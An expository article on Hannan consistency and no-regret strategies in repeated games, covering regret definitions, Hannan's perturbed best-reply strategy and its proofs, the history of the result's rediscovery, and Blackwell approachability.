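# Hannan consistency and the repeated play of unknown games

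## Repeated games, regret and Hannan consistency

The theory of repeated games studies players who meet in the same game many times. One branch asks what a single player can secure without assuming anything about how the others behave. No strategy can guarantee a low loss, since the others may be able to make every action lead to a high loss. The player can instead compare their total loss with that of the single action that would have done best if played every round. James Hannan, a statistician at Michigan State University, proved in 1957 that a player who randomizes in the right way can make the difference per round shrink to zero, whatever the others do. Hannan assumed that the player knows the payoff matrix. Later authors, starting with Alfredo Baños in 1968, asked whether a player who sees only their own payoffs can do the same.

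The result has several names because several fields found it separately. Economists often call it "universal consistency", and computer scientists call it "no-regret" play. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi say in *A Conversation with James Hannan* (2010) that the name "Hannan consistency" may come from Hart and Mas-Colell's *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies* (1999). They add that computer scientists rediscovered Hannan's work only in the 1990s.

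### The game and the order of play

The player has $N$ actions, numbered $1,\dots,N$. The opponents together choose a move $j$ from a finite list. There may be one opponent or many, and they may coordinate, so nothing is lost by treating their joint choice as a single move. When the player takes action $i$ and the opponents make move $j$, the player suffers a loss $\ell(i,j)$ between 0 and 1. The table of these numbers is the loss matrix. (A payoff is a loss with the sign reversed, and rescaling brings any bounded payoff into this range.)

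A mixed strategy is a probability distribution $p=(p_1,\dots,p_N)$ over the player's actions. Its expected loss against the move $j$ is $\ell(p,j)=\sum_i p_i\,\ell(i,j)$.

In round $t$, the player uses everything learned so far to choose a mixed strategy $p_t$, and the opponents then choose their move $J_t$. The player draws an action $I_t$ from $p_t$, suffers the loss $\ell(I_t,J_t)$, and receives some feedback. The opponents may know the player's whole method, and so may be able to calculate $p_t$ exactly, but they choose $J_t$ without seeing $I_t$, and everything that follows depends on this assumption.

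Matching pennies is the smallest game in which these ideas matter. The player and one opponent each name heads or tails, and the player wants the two choices to match.

| | Opponent: heads | Opponent: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player: heads** | 0 | 1 |
| **Player: tails** | 1 | 0 |

### External regret

After $n$ rounds the player's external regret is

$$R_n=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ell(I_t,J_t)\;-\;\min_{i=1,\dots,N}\;\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ell(i,J_t).$$

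The first sum is the player's actual loss, and the second is what the best single action would have lost against the same moves by the opponents. Suppose that in ten rounds of matching pennies the opponent plays heads seven times and the player guesses wrong five times. Guessing heads every time would have lost three rounds, so the regret is 5 − 3 = 2.

Regret can also be negative. If the opponent alternates between heads and tails and the player matches every time, the player loses nothing while each fixed action loses half the rounds, so $R_n=-n/2$.

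A strategy is Hannan consistent if, whatever the opponents do,

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\;\frac{R_n}{n}\;\le\;0\qquad\text{with probability }1.$$

The probability here refers to the random draws, not to any assumed distribution over opponents: one strategy has to work against all of them. Regret may keep growing for ever, so long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A regret of $\sqrt n$ is fine; a regret of $n/100$ is not. (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, the standard textbook, first write the condition with an equals sign and later with $\le$. Since regret can be negative, the inequality is the one to keep.)

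It is often more useful to read the condition in terms of the opponents' empirical frequencies. The average loss of a fixed action $i$ depends only on how often the opponents made each move, not on the order of the moves, so the best fixed action in hindsight is the best reply to those frequencies. Hart and Mas-Colell define the property this way. A Hannan-consistent player does as well in the long run as someone who knew the frequencies in advance but not the order of the moves.

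### Why the benchmark is one fixed action

No player can keep up with the more ambitious benchmark of the best action in each separate round. If the opponent in matching pennies tosses a fair coin every round, every strategy loses half the rounds in expectation, while a sequence of guesses chosen afterwards loses none, so the average shortfall is $n/2$. The shortfall can grow with the number of actions $N$. In *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, Blum and Mansour consider an adversary who, in each round, assigns loss 0 to the action to which the player gives the lowest probability and loss 1 to every other action. That lowest probability is at most $1/N$, so the player's expected loss is at least $n(1-1/N)$, while the best sequence of actions in hindsight has zero loss.

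The single fixed action is a rather weak standard. Fudenberg and Levine (1995) illustrate this in *Conditional Universal Consistency* with an opponent in matching pennies who alternates between heads and tails. A player who wins only half the rounds against this opponent has no regret, even though the pattern is easy to spot and a player who spotted it could win every round from then on.

Fudenberg and Levine use a benchmark between these two. They sort the rounds into categories using only what the player knows before seeing the opponent's move, and compare the player with the best action in each category. If the category is the opponent's previous move, matching pennies has four comparison rules, and one of them ("name the opposite of what came last") beats the alternating opponent completely. Their players can meet this standard if the number of categories in use, divided by the number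 of rounds, goes to zero. With a separate category for every round, the standard would be the same as the impossible benchmark.

Let $S_n$ be the number of different action sequences of length $n$ that the comparison rules can produce. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that if $(\ln S_n)/n\to 0$, some randomized player has vanishing average regret against all of the rules at once. For single actions, $S_n=N$, so the condition holds. It also holds for rules that may change action, if the number of changes grows slowly enough. For all possible sequences, $S_n=N^n$, so the ratio stays at $\ln N$ and the condition fails, as the example of the coin-tossing opponent shows it must.

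The theory keeps returning to the single-action benchmark mostly because the richer benchmarks reduce to it. A player can treat each comparison rule as an action, with a loss equal to what the rule would have lost that round, and run the same strategy on this longer list. This increases $N$, but under full information the best bounds depend on $N$ only through its logarithm.

### Three levels of knowledge

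How hard it is to keep regret low depends on what the player learns after each round. Hannan's player knows the loss matrix and sees the opponents' moves, so after each round the player can read from column $J_t$ the loss that each action would have produced.

Full information means that after each round the player is told that column directly, that is, the loss that each of their actions would have brought. They need not know the matrix, how many opponents there are, or even that there is a game. For controlling regret, this is as good as knowing the matrix, since the definition of $R_n$ depends on the opponents only through these losses. The matrix could even change from round to round. A player who knows the matrix can also plan before the first round, which matters for the value of the game below.

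Under bandit feedback, the player learns only the loss of the action they played. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines that a gambler plays one at a time. An unknown game is a repeated game with bandit feedback in which a player knows only their own set of actions and the losses they have received. They may not know how many others are playing.

In matching pennies, a player who knows the matrix and loses on heads can infer that tails would have won, so they lose no information under bandit feedback in this game. But a player who has only two unlabelled buttons and receives a loss of 1 cannot tell whether the other button would have given a loss of 0 or 1. This player cannot even calculate their own regret, so it is surprising that they can control it.

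### Opponents who respond and opponents who do not

An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence of moves $j_1,j_2,\dots$ before play begins. The weather is a fair example because it does not respond to forecasts. A non-oblivious adversary chooses each move as a function of the player's past actions, $J_t=g_t(I_1,\dots,I_{t-1})$. Other players in a game are usually non-oblivious, and so is a stock market in which the player's own trades move the price.

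The second sum in the definition of regret, $\sum_t\ell(i,J_t)$, holds the opponent's moves $J_1,\dots,J_n$ fixed. A non-oblivious adversary might have moved differently if the player had taken action $i$ in every round, so this sum may not equal what the player would have lost. The definition is unaffected, but a later section considers whether this makes external regret the wrong quantity to minimize.

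One might expect a strategy that copes with oblivious adversaries to break down against opponents who respond. Under full information it often does not, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show why. Suppose that the player's mixed strategy $p_t$ depends only on the opponents' past moves, and not on the player's own past draws. Suppose also that against every fixed sequence of moves the player's expected regret is at most $B$. Now let the opponent respond. Whatever sequence of moves results, the player passes through exactly the mixed strategies they would have used had someone written that sequence down beforehand. So for every action $i$,

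$$\sum_{t=1}^n \ell(p_t,J_t)-\sum_{t=1}^n\ell(i,J_t)\;\le\;B .$$

It remains to get from expected losses to actual ones. In each round the draw $I_t$ may be luckier or unluckier than $p_t$ promises, but the deviations average to zero given the past, and a standard inequality for such sums (Hoeffding–Azuma) limits how far they add up. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_n\;\le\;B+\sqrt{\frac n2\ln\frac1\delta}.$$

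For 10,000 rounds and $\delta=0.01$ the extra term is about 152, or 1.5 per cent of the rounds.

The argument does not carry over unchanged to bandit feedback, where the player's next mixed strategy has to depend on their past draws because those draws determine which losses they saw.

### Why the player must randomize

Take a player in matching pennies who never randomizes, so that the history of play settles the next action with certainty. An opponent who knows the rule can calculate that action and name the other side. The player then loses all $n$ rounds. If the opponent named heads $a$ times, constant tails would have lost $a$ rounds and constant heads $n-a$, and the smaller of the two numbers is at most $n/2$. Hence

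$$R_n\;\ge\;n-\frac n2=\frac n2 .$$

This holds for every deterministic rule, even against an oblivious adversary. The opponent's moves determine the player's actions, so the opponent can work out the entire sequence before play begins and commit to it. With $N$ actions, Blum and Mansour use the same construction, with a loss of 1 for whichever action the player takes and 0 for all the others. The player loses $n$ in total, but some action was played at most $n/N$ times and therefore has a total loss of at most $n/N$.

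Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, is the best-known method that fails in this way. The player counts how often the opponents have made each move and plays the best reply to those frequencies. Since this is the action with the lowest total loss so far, the method is also called "following the leader". It is probably the first method a sensible person would try. In matching pennies, the player names whichever side the opponent has named more often, and we assume that ties go to heads.

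The opponent opens with tails. The player, with no history to go on, names heads and loses. Tails now leads by one, so the player names tails, but the opponent names heads and the player loses again. The counts are now level, so the player returns to heads, and the opponent returns to tails. The opponent keeps alternating in this way, and after $n$ rounds (with $n$ even) the player has lost all $n$, while always naming heads or always naming tails would have lost $n/2$.

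Tossing a coin to break ties does not fix the method. The player then loses half of the tied rounds on average and still loses all of the others, for a total of $3n/4$ and an expected regret of $n/4$. The method can also fail without ties. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give a similar alternating sequence that opens with a fractional loss. As printed, both actions start with a loss of 1/2, so the outcome still depends on the tie rule. This can be corrected by starting the first action with a loss of 1/2 and the second with 0, then in each later round giving a loss of 1 to the action with the smaller cumulative loss and 0 to the other. No tie ever occurs, and fictitious play loses every round after the first.

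The alternating opponent hurts the player by making it switch actions every round. In *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play*, Fudenberg and Levine find that fictitious play does nearly as well as the best reply to the historical frequencies, provided it switches infrequently.

This failure does not contradict Julia Robinson's 1951 theorem that if both players of a two-person zero-sum game use fictitious play, the frequencies of their actions converge to an equilibrium. Hannan consistency is a property that one player's strategy must have against every opponent. Robinson's theorem guarantees nothing to a player whose opponent stops using fictitious play.

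A modest amount of randomness repairs the method. Hannan added random noise to the past totals before picking the leader. In *Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent*, Li (2016) has the player pick past rounds at random and play the best reply to the opponents' moves in those rounds only. Another well-studied strategy gives each action a probability that falls exponentially with its accumulated loss. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that if the player knows $n$ in advance and tunes the rate of decline to it, the bound $B$ above is $\sqrt{(n\ln N)/2}$. They also show that no strategy can improve on this in general when $n$ and $N$ are large. For matching pennies over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 59.

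Randomizing alone is not sufficient, though. In matching pennies, a player who tosses a fair coin every round has an expected loss of $n/2$ against any opponent. If the opponent plays heads every time, always playing heads would have lost nothing, so the expected regret is again $n/2$.

### Hannan consistency secures the value of the game

The coin-tosser does have one thing to show for it: an expected loss of 1/2 per round that no opponent can push higher. In a two-person zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other side's gain, the smallest expected loss that a player who knows the matrix can guarantee in one round is the value of the game,

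$$V=\min_p\max_q \ell(p,q)=\max_q\min_p \ell(p,q).$$

Here $q$ is a mixed strategy of the opponent, and $\ell(p,q)$ is the expected loss when both sides randomize. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the two expressions are equal. In matching pennies $V=1/2$, and a player achieves it by tossing a fair coin.

A Hannan-consistent player secures the same amount without calculating it. The proof, as Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give it, takes a few lines. Let $\hat q_n$ be the empirical frequencies of the opponent's moves in the first $n$ rounds. Then

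$$\min_i\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\ell(i,J_t)\;=\;\min_i\ell(i,\hat q_n)\;=\;\min_p\ell(p,\hat q_n)\;\le\;\max_q\min_p\ell(p,q)\;=\;V .$$

The first equality holds because only the frequencies matter to a fixed action. The second holds because the expected loss of a mixed strategy is an average of the losses of single actions, and so cannot be lower than the lowest of them. The inequality holds because $\hat q_n$ is one of the distributions $q$ over which the maximum runs. By Hannan consistency the player's average loss exceeds the left-hand side by an amount whose limit superior is at most zero. Therefore

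$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\ell(I_t,J_t)\;\le\;V\qquad\text{with probability }1.$$

This argument does not use the opponent's losses, so it holds whether or not the game is zero-sum and whatever the opponent is trying to achieve. $V$ is the worst-case level in the player's own matrix. Fictitious play lacks this guarantee, and against the alternating opponent its average loss was 1, twice the value.

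A player who knows the matrix can get $V$ in expectation from the first round, without any learning, by playing a mixed strategy that attains the minimum, but may then do no better than $V$. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies names heads in 70 per cent of the rounds, in any order and for any reason. A player who tosses a fair coin still loses half the time on average. Always playing heads would lose only 30 per cent of the rounds, so a Hannan-consistent player's long-run average loss is at most 0.3. In general, if the opponent's long-run frequency of heads is $f$, the guarantee is the smaller of $f$ and $1-f$, which is below 1/2 unless the opponent plays heads and tails equally often. A competent opponent will do so, and two Hannan-consistent players in a zero-sum game hold each other to $V$ in the long run.

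These results also have versions for a finite number of rounds, because the average loss is at most the best fixed action's average loss plus $R_n/n$. For the exponential strategy in 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, the two terms computed earlier (59 and 152) give a regret of at most about 211, with probability at least 0.99. The average loss is then at most 0.521 against any opponent, however skilful, and at most 0.321 against the one who favours heads.

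## Hannan's 1957 strategy: best reply to a randomly perturbed past

Hannan came to repeated games from statistics. As a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, he worked under Herbert Robbins, who wanted to know how a statistician should make many decisions of the same kind together. Robbins called this the compound decision problem. In his original example, the statistician must guess $n$ unrelated quantities, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$, from one measurement of each, with a normally distributed error of variance 1. If the statistician treats each quantity separately, the natural rule is to guess that it has the same sign as its measurement, which is wrong about 16 per cent of the time.

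Robbins's procedure pools the measurements. If a fraction $\theta$ of the quantities equal $+1$, the average measurement lies close to $2\theta-1$, so the statistician can estimate $\theta$ from it. If $\theta$ is 0.9, even a measurement of $-0.5$ more probably comes from a $+1$ than from a $-1$. The best cut-off then moves from 0 to about $-1.1$, and the error rate falls to about 7 per cent. The procedure does not assume that the quantities came from a probability distribution, since $\theta$ is just the frequency of $+1$ in the list. The statistician does nearly as well as someone who knew $\theta$ and applied the best single rule to every measurement, and Hannan later used this same standard for games.

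In an interview with Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, Hannan recalled asking Robbins about decisions made one after another. Robbins replied that a statistician who has all the data before deciding anything can estimate the frequencies, but that the problem is harder when each decision must rely on only the data so far. The frequencies so far may differ from the final ones, and the cases can come in an order that makes the frequencies misleading at every stage, as happens when fictitious play faces the alternating opponent. Hannan's 1957 paper, "Approximation to Bayes Risk in Repeated Play", isolates the problem of order by replacing the statistical decisions with games in which the player sees the opponents' past moves exactly and so has nothing to estimate.

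### What Hannan proved

Hannan's player knows the whole loss matrix and learns the opponents' move after each round. Subert (1967), in *Repetitive Play of an Unknown Game Against Nature*, identifies this assumption as common to Hannan and David Blackwell, who reached a similar result by a different, geometric route at about the same time. If the opponents have $m$ possible moves, then before round $t$ the player has $m$ counts, one for each move, that add up to $t-1$. Fictitious play uses the best reply to these counts. Hannan's player first draws $m$ independent numbers uniformly from between 0 and 1, multiplies them by $\sqrt{6(t-1)/m}$, adds them to the counts, and plays the best reply to the result.

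Chen (1997), in *Applications of Play Against Past Strategies in Repetitions of a Game*, restates the theorem in a form that is easy to translate. With losses between 0 and 1, and leaving out duplicate and dominated actions, the expected regret satisfies

$$-\sqrt{\tfrac32\,mn}\;\le\;\mathbb E\,R_n\;\le\;\sqrt{6\,mn}$$

for every $n$ and every sequence of moves by the opponents. In matching pennies $m=2$, so over 10,000 rounds the expected regret lies between about $-173$ and 346. Per round, the upper limit shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

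The noise grows like $\sqrt t$ while the counts grow like $t$. The noise can therefore change which of two actions the player chooses when their past results are close, but not for long when one is clearly ahead. The player does not need to know the number of rounds in advance, and the bound does not contain the number of the player's own actions. Hannan first proved a bound $N/2$ times as large, then found an argument that removed this factor.

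The lower limit means that the strategy cannot beat the best fixed action by much, even against an opponent as predictable as the one who alternates between heads and tails.

Gilliland's *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision Problems* later extended Hannan's strategies to opponents with a countably infinite set of moves.

### The strategy with noise on the losses

Most modern accounts add the noise directly to each action's total loss, a version that needs only full information. Before round $t$, the player does three things.

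1. Add up what each action $i$ would have lost so far: $L_{i,t-1}=\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\ell(i,J_s)$.
2. Draw an independent random number $Z_{i,t}$ for each action, uniform on $[0,D]$.
3. Play the action with the smallest value of $L_{i,t-1}+Z_{i,t}$.

Here is a short run of matching pennies with $D=4$ and made-up noise values, against the opponent who alternates, starting with tails. Each pair lists heads before tails.

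| Round | Past losses | Noise | Sum | Player | Opponent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 1.3, 2.9 | 1.3, 2.9 | heads | tails | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 3.1 | 1.6, 3.1 | heads | heads | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 3.4, 0.8 | 4.4, 1.8 | tails | tails | 0 |
| 4 | 2, 1 | 2.2, 1.7 | 4.2, 2.7 | tails | heads | 1 |
| 5 | 2, 2 | 0.9, 2.5 | 2.9, 4.5 | heads | tails | 1 |
| 6 | 3, 2 | 1.1, 3.6 | 4.1, 5.6 | heads | heads | 0 |

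The player loses three rounds, as would either fixed action, so the regret is zero. Fictitious play (with ties going to heads) would lose all six. In rounds 2 and 6, the player avoids a loss because the noise reverses a one-point lead.

The draws above were slightly lucky. With $D=4$, the player chooses an action that is one point ahead with probability $1-\tfrac12(3/4)^2=23/32$, or about 72 per cent. The player therefore loses each even-numbered round with probability 0.72, whereas fictitious play loses it for certain. The expected regret over the six rounds is about 0.66.

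More noise helps against this opponent. With $D=141$, the player chooses an action that is one point ahead with probability 0.507, and the expected regret over 10,000 rounds is about 35. But more noise increases the regret against an opponent who names heads every time, because the leading action needs a larger lead before the player chooses it reliably. The expected regret is then about $D/6$, which is 24 for $D=141$ and 1,667 for $D=10{,}000$.

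### Why the noise works

The proof compares the player with an imaginary one who can see one round ahead. For now, let the player draw a single set of noise values $Z_1,\dots,Z_N$ and keep it for all rounds, and let the adversary be oblivious. The imaginary player includes the losses of round $t$ in the totals before choosing for round $t$:

$$\hat I_t=\text{the action with the smallest }L_{i,t}+Z_i .$$

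This player's total loss is at most $\min_i L_{i,n}+D$. To see why, treat the noise as the losses of an extra round 0, in which the imaginary player takes the action $\hat I_0$ with the smallest $Z_i$. The claim is that after every round $t$,

$$Z_{\hat I_0}+\sum_{s=1}^{t}\ell(\hat I_s,J_s)\;\le\;\min_i\,(L_{i,t}+Z_i).$$

At $t=0$ the two sides are equal. Suppose the claim holds after round $t-1$. The right-hand side is the smallest perturbed total, so the left-hand side is at most the perturbed total of the imaginary player's next action, $\hat I_t$. Adding that action's loss in round $t$ to both sides of this bound gives the sum up to round $t$ on the left and $L_{\hat I_t,t}+Z_{\hat I_t}$ on the right. The latter is the new minimum because the imaginary player chose $\hat I_t$ to minimize the perturbed total through round $t$, so the claim holds after round $t$ too. After the last round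 the minimum is at most $\min_i L_{i,n}+D$, and dropping $Z_{\hat I_0}$, which cannot be negative, gives the result.

Without noise ($D=0$), the imaginary player has no regret. To show how much looking ahead helps in matching pennies, Mingfei Li (2008), in *Strategies in Repeated Games*, calculates the exact losses when both players break ties with a fair coin. Let $T$ be the number of rounds after which the opponent has played heads and tails equally often. The imaginary player's expected regret is $-T/2$. The expected regret of fictitious play is $+T/2$, plus another 1/2 if the counts are unequal at the end. So fictitious play accumulates regret only through ties, when the lead may change. The alternating opponent produces $n/2$ ties. An opponent who tosses a fair coin produces only about 79 on average in 10,000 rounds, which gives fictitious play an expected regret of about 40.

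It remains to show that noise makes the real player behave almost like the imaginary one. The real player uses the point with coordinates $L_{i,t-1}+Z_i$, which is uniformly distributed over an $N$-dimensional cube with sides of length $D$. The imaginary player's point is uniformly distributed over the same cube shifted by the losses of round $t$, which are at most 1 in each direction. The shift in direction $i$ moves at most a fraction $1/D$ of the cube outside its old position, so the two cubes overlap except for a fraction of at most $N/D$. A point in the overlap leads both players to the same action. Their probabilities of choosing an action from any given set therefore differ by at most $N/D$, and since no loss exceeds 1, so do their expected losses in round $t$.

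Adding up over $n$ rounds gives

$$\mathbb E\,R_n\;\le\;D+\frac{nN}{D}.$$

The first term is the cost of the noise and the second is the cost of not seeing ahead. They are equal when $D=\sqrt{nN}$, and this choice gives the smallest bound,

$$\mathbb E\,R_n\;\le\;2\sqrt{nN}.$$

For matching pennies over 10,000 rounds, $D$ is about 141 and the bound is about 283. The bound is pessimistic, judging by the figures of 35 and 24 for the two simple opponents. One reason is that only one of the two actions loses in each round, so the cube moves in only one direction at a time.

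A player who does not know the number of rounds $n$ can let the noise grow, with $D_t=\sqrt{2tN}$ in round $t$. If the player makes one set of uniform draws and rescales it each round, the first step of the proof still works, because growing noise only adds to the perturbed totals. The bound becomes $D_n+\sum_t N/D_t$, which is at most $\sqrt{8nN}$, or $\sqrt2$ times the bound for known $n$.

The dependence on $N$ is worse than it needs to be. The exponential strategy of the previous section has a bound that grows only like $\sqrt{\ln N}$, and Hannan's strategy can achieve the same growth with a different kind of noise. If the player subtracts suitably scaled Gumbel noise (whose distribution is a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) from each action's total loss, the probability of choosing an action falls exponentially with its total loss, so the two strategies choose actions with the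 same probabilities.

Whether perturbing the counts or the losses gives the better bound depends on the game. If the opponents have two moves and the player has 1,000 actions, Hannan's bound is about $3.5\sqrt n$, compared with $63\sqrt n$ for uniform noise on the losses. Perturbing the losses gives the better bound if they can be any numbers between 0 and 1. Chen covers this case by writing each column of losses as a mixture of the $2^N$ columns that contain only zeros and ones, which in effect gives the opponents $m=2^N$ moves. With only ten actions, Hannan's bound is then about $78\sqrt n$, while noise on the losses gives $6.3\sqrt n$ if the player knows $n$ and $8.9\sqrt n$ otherwise.

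### Why the noise must be fresh

The proof used one set of noise values for all rounds. Against an oblivious adversary, drawing new noise from the same distribution each round would give the same expected regret. The expected loss in a round depends only on the distribution of that round's noise, and the expected total loss is the sum of these expected losses even if the noise is dependent across rounds.

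A non-oblivious adversary can exploit reused noise, because the player's actions reveal it. In matching pennies, only the difference between the two noise values matters. Each time the player chooses heads or tails, an opponent who knows the method learns which side of a threshold this difference lies on, and narrows it down further when the player switches.

The opponent does not need to do the calculation. Mingfei Li describes an opponent who, after three opening moves, keeps repeating the same side and switches each time the player matches it. The player draws noise once and scales it in Hannan's way. If the noise favours the wrong side at the start, which happens with positive probability, the player wins only two rounds in each cycle of at least five. The player then loses at least 3/5 of the rounds in the long run, while the better fixed action loses at most half, so the average regret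 never falls below 1/10.

Hannan had no reason to deal with this problem, because in the 1957 theorems the player's move is in effect the whole mixed strategy and the loss is its expected value. The opponent therefore has no individual draws to watch.

A player who draws new noise in every round is safe. The mixed strategy $p_t$ then depends only on the opponents' past moves, so the previous section's argument about opponents who respond applies. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

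$$R_n\;\le\;2\sqrt{nN}+\sqrt{\frac n2\ln\frac1\delta},$$

or about 435 for 10,000 rounds of matching pennies and $\delta=0.01$.

Hannan consistency is a statement about the limit, so it needs the version with growing noise. Its first term is $\sqrt{8nN}$. Set $\delta=1/n^2$ for each $n$. The sum of these probabilities is finite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 the bound fails for only finitely many $n$. For all larger $n$,

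$$R_n\;\le\;\sqrt{8nN}+\sqrt{n\ln n},$$

and dividing by $n$ gives a quantity that goes to zero.

### How others found the result again

For more than thirty years few people knew exactly what Hannan had proved. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi partly blame the paper's cryptic style and notation, and say that early on only Hannan's students and a few others knew the details. Mingfei Li searched the later literature and found several results that were already in Hannan's paper. One is a method for predicting a sequence of zeros and ones, published in 1992 by Meir Feder, Neri Merhav and Michael Gutman. It predicts 1 with a probability that rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the past frequency of ones crosses a narrow band around 1/2. Li shows that this is Hannan's strategy for matching pennies, with noise on only one of the two counts.

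A year later Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proposed a rule for choosing between two forecasters. Let $d$ be the amount by which the first forecaster's total loss exceeds the second's after $t-1$ rounds. Their rule follows the second forecaster with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{d}{2(t-1)^s},$$

replaced by 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range, where $s$ is a constant from 1/2 up to but not including 1. With $s=1/2$, a forecaster who is five points ahead after 100 rounds gets a probability of 0.75. The rule amounts to adding uniform noise between $-(t-1)^s$ and $(t-1)^s$ to the difference $d$ and then following whoever is ahead.

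Chen proved that this is a case of Hannan's strategy. A round with two forecasters has four extreme outcomes, in which neither, only the first, only the second, or both suffer a loss of 1, and any other pair of losses is a mixture of these. Hannan's theorem then applies with $m=4$. It gives a slightly stronger conclusion than Foster and Vohra's, shows that $s=1/2$ is the best choice, and extends to any number of forecasters. Hannan had been a weather forecaster in the US Army during the Second World War. He told Gilliland and Ramamoorthi that he and his colleagues at one point made their forecasts by looking up past days with similar conditions and predicting the weather that had usually followed.

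In 2006 *The New York Times* used the episode in an article about scientists who rediscover others' findings. In the article, Vohra explained that papers on the result had such different titles that it was hard to see how anyone would search for it. The article misprinted Hannan's name as "James Hanna".

In computer science the strategy became popular under the name "follow the perturbed leader", largely through a 2005 paper by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala. Part of its appeal there is that a program can use it without listing every possible action. A driver who chooses a route across a city every morning may have millions of routes, too many to keep a separate probability for each. But a program that finds the quickest route from the delays on each road is easy to write, and running it after adding noise to each road's delay gives a perturbed best reply.

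### Noise that the player need not invent

The noise can come from measurement errors instead of a random number generator. Soon after Hannan's paper, Ester Samuel applied his idea to the sequential form of Robbins's statistical problem, where the statistician has only estimates of the past frequencies, and added artificial noise to those estimates. John Van Ryzin then showed that the artificial noise was unnecessary. Jílovec and Šubert (1967), in *Repetitive play of a game against nature*, derived both results from general theorems for an opponent with two moves. The measurement errors already perturb the frequencies, and the sum of $t$ independent errors typically has a size of about $\sqrt t$, the growth Hannan prescribed. Because these errors accumulate, the noise in one round is closely related to the noise in the next, but this does no harm when the opponent is nature and does not respond.

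The noise can also come from imagined future moves. Hannan's paper also gives the best possible strategy for a player who knows $n$. In matching pennies, a player using this strategy tosses a fair coin for each round after the current one, adds these imagined moves to the opponent's real ones, and names the side with the higher count, breaking ties with another toss. The noise shrinks as fewer rounds remain, and in the last round the player uses fictitious play.

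This strategy has the same expected regret against every fixed sequence of moves. Mingfei Li shows that it is close to $\sqrt{n/2\pi}$, or about 40 for 10,000 rounds. No strategy has a better guarantee, because every strategy has this expected regret against an opponent who tosses a fair coin. Thomas Cover published the same strategy in 1967 without mentioning Hannan's, and more general versions followed in the 1990s.

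Sampled fictitious play takes its noise from the past itself. In the 2016 paper on this method, Zifan Li and Ambuj Tewari have the player include each earlier round in the sample with probability 1/2. This is a form of Hannan's idea. Let $\varepsilon_s$ be $+1$ if round $s$ is in the sample and $-1$ if it is not. Then twice the loss of action $i$ in the sampled rounds equals

$$L_{i,t-1}+\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\varepsilon_s\,\ell(i,J_s),$$

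which is the true total plus random noise. The noise usually grows like $\sqrt t$ without any tuning by the player. It also differs from the noise in the proof above, because it depends on the opponents' moves and may be very small if two actions have had nearly the same losses. The overlapping cubes are then no help.

Li and Tewari instead bound the probability that the lead between two actions changes in a given round. This can happen only if a sum of random signs, each multiplied by a past difference in losses, lands in a particular short interval. Paul Erdős's 1945 theorem limits this probability to a constant divided by $\sqrt k$ if $k$ of the differences are not too small. To handle differences of very unequal sizes, Li and Tewari sort the rounds into about $\log\log n$ groups and apply the theorem to each.

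Their bound on expected regret grows like $N^2\sqrt{n\log\log n}$, which is enough for Hannan consistency if the player draws a new sample in each round. If the player uses a single set of coin tosses throughout, an opponent who responds can again force regret that grows in proportion to $n$. The constants in the bound are so large that, for matching pennies with losses scaled to between 0 and 1, it falls below the trivial limit of $n$ only after about 236,000 rounds. Dennis Gilliland and Inha Jung had already proved a better result for that game in 2006, for a player who draws $t-1$ past rounds with replacement. If the opponent names heads in a fraction $f$ of the rounds, the regret is at most a constant plus a multiple of $\sqrt{n\min(f,1-f)}$, so the bound is smallest against opponents who strongly favour one side.

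## Regret matching with a known payoff matrix

David Blackwell's geometric route to low regret needs no added noise. It treats the player's regrets as the coordinates of a point and asks which way the next round will push that point. In 2000 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell used this geometry to justify regret matching, a rule that needs only a running tally for each action. The player needs the loss matrix or full information. (A later section deals with players who must estimate their regrets.)

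### Regret as a vector

The regret for action $i$ after $n$ rounds is

$$R_{i,n}=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(\ell(I_t,J_t)-\ell(i,J_t)\big),$$

and the external regret $R_n$ is the largest of these $N$ numbers. Write $\mathbf R_n$ for the whole list and $\mathbf r_t$ for the change in round $t$. A strategy is Hannan consistent exactly when the average vector $\mathbf R_n/n$ approaches the region where no entry is positive, with probability 1 and whatever the opponents do.

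In matching pennies, the region is the lower left quarter of the plane. A player who names heads changes only the regret for tails, which falls by one after a match and rises by one after a mismatch. Naming tails changes only the regret for heads. The opponent wants to push the point up or to the right, but must choose without knowing which coordinate the player's choice will change.

### Blackwell's approachability theorem

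Blackwell's theorem of 1956 concerns games in which each round produces a vector of losses instead of a single number. A set $S$ of vectors is approachable if the player has a strategy that makes the distance between the average loss vector and $S$ go to zero with probability 1, whatever the opponents do. For a closed convex set the theorem gives a complete test:

- $S$ is approachable if and only if every half-space that contains $S$ is approachable.
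- A half-space $\{u: a\cdot u\le c\}$ is approachable if and only if some mixed strategy $p$ keeps the expected loss vector inside it in a single round, that is, $a\cdot\boldsymbol\ell(p,j)\le c$ for every move $j$.

The weights $a$ turn the loss vector into one number, so the condition on a half-space is that an ordinary zero-sum game has value at most $c$. The theorem thus reduces a problem about infinitely many rounds to a collection of one-round games.

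Checking a few half-spaces whose intersection is $S$ is not enough. Suppose the player has two actions, which give the loss vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ whatever the opponents do. The player can keep either entry at zero, but not both, because the averages of the two entries always add up to 1. The region where neither entry is positive is therefore not approachable. It lies in the half-space $u_1+u_2\le 0$, which is not approachable either.

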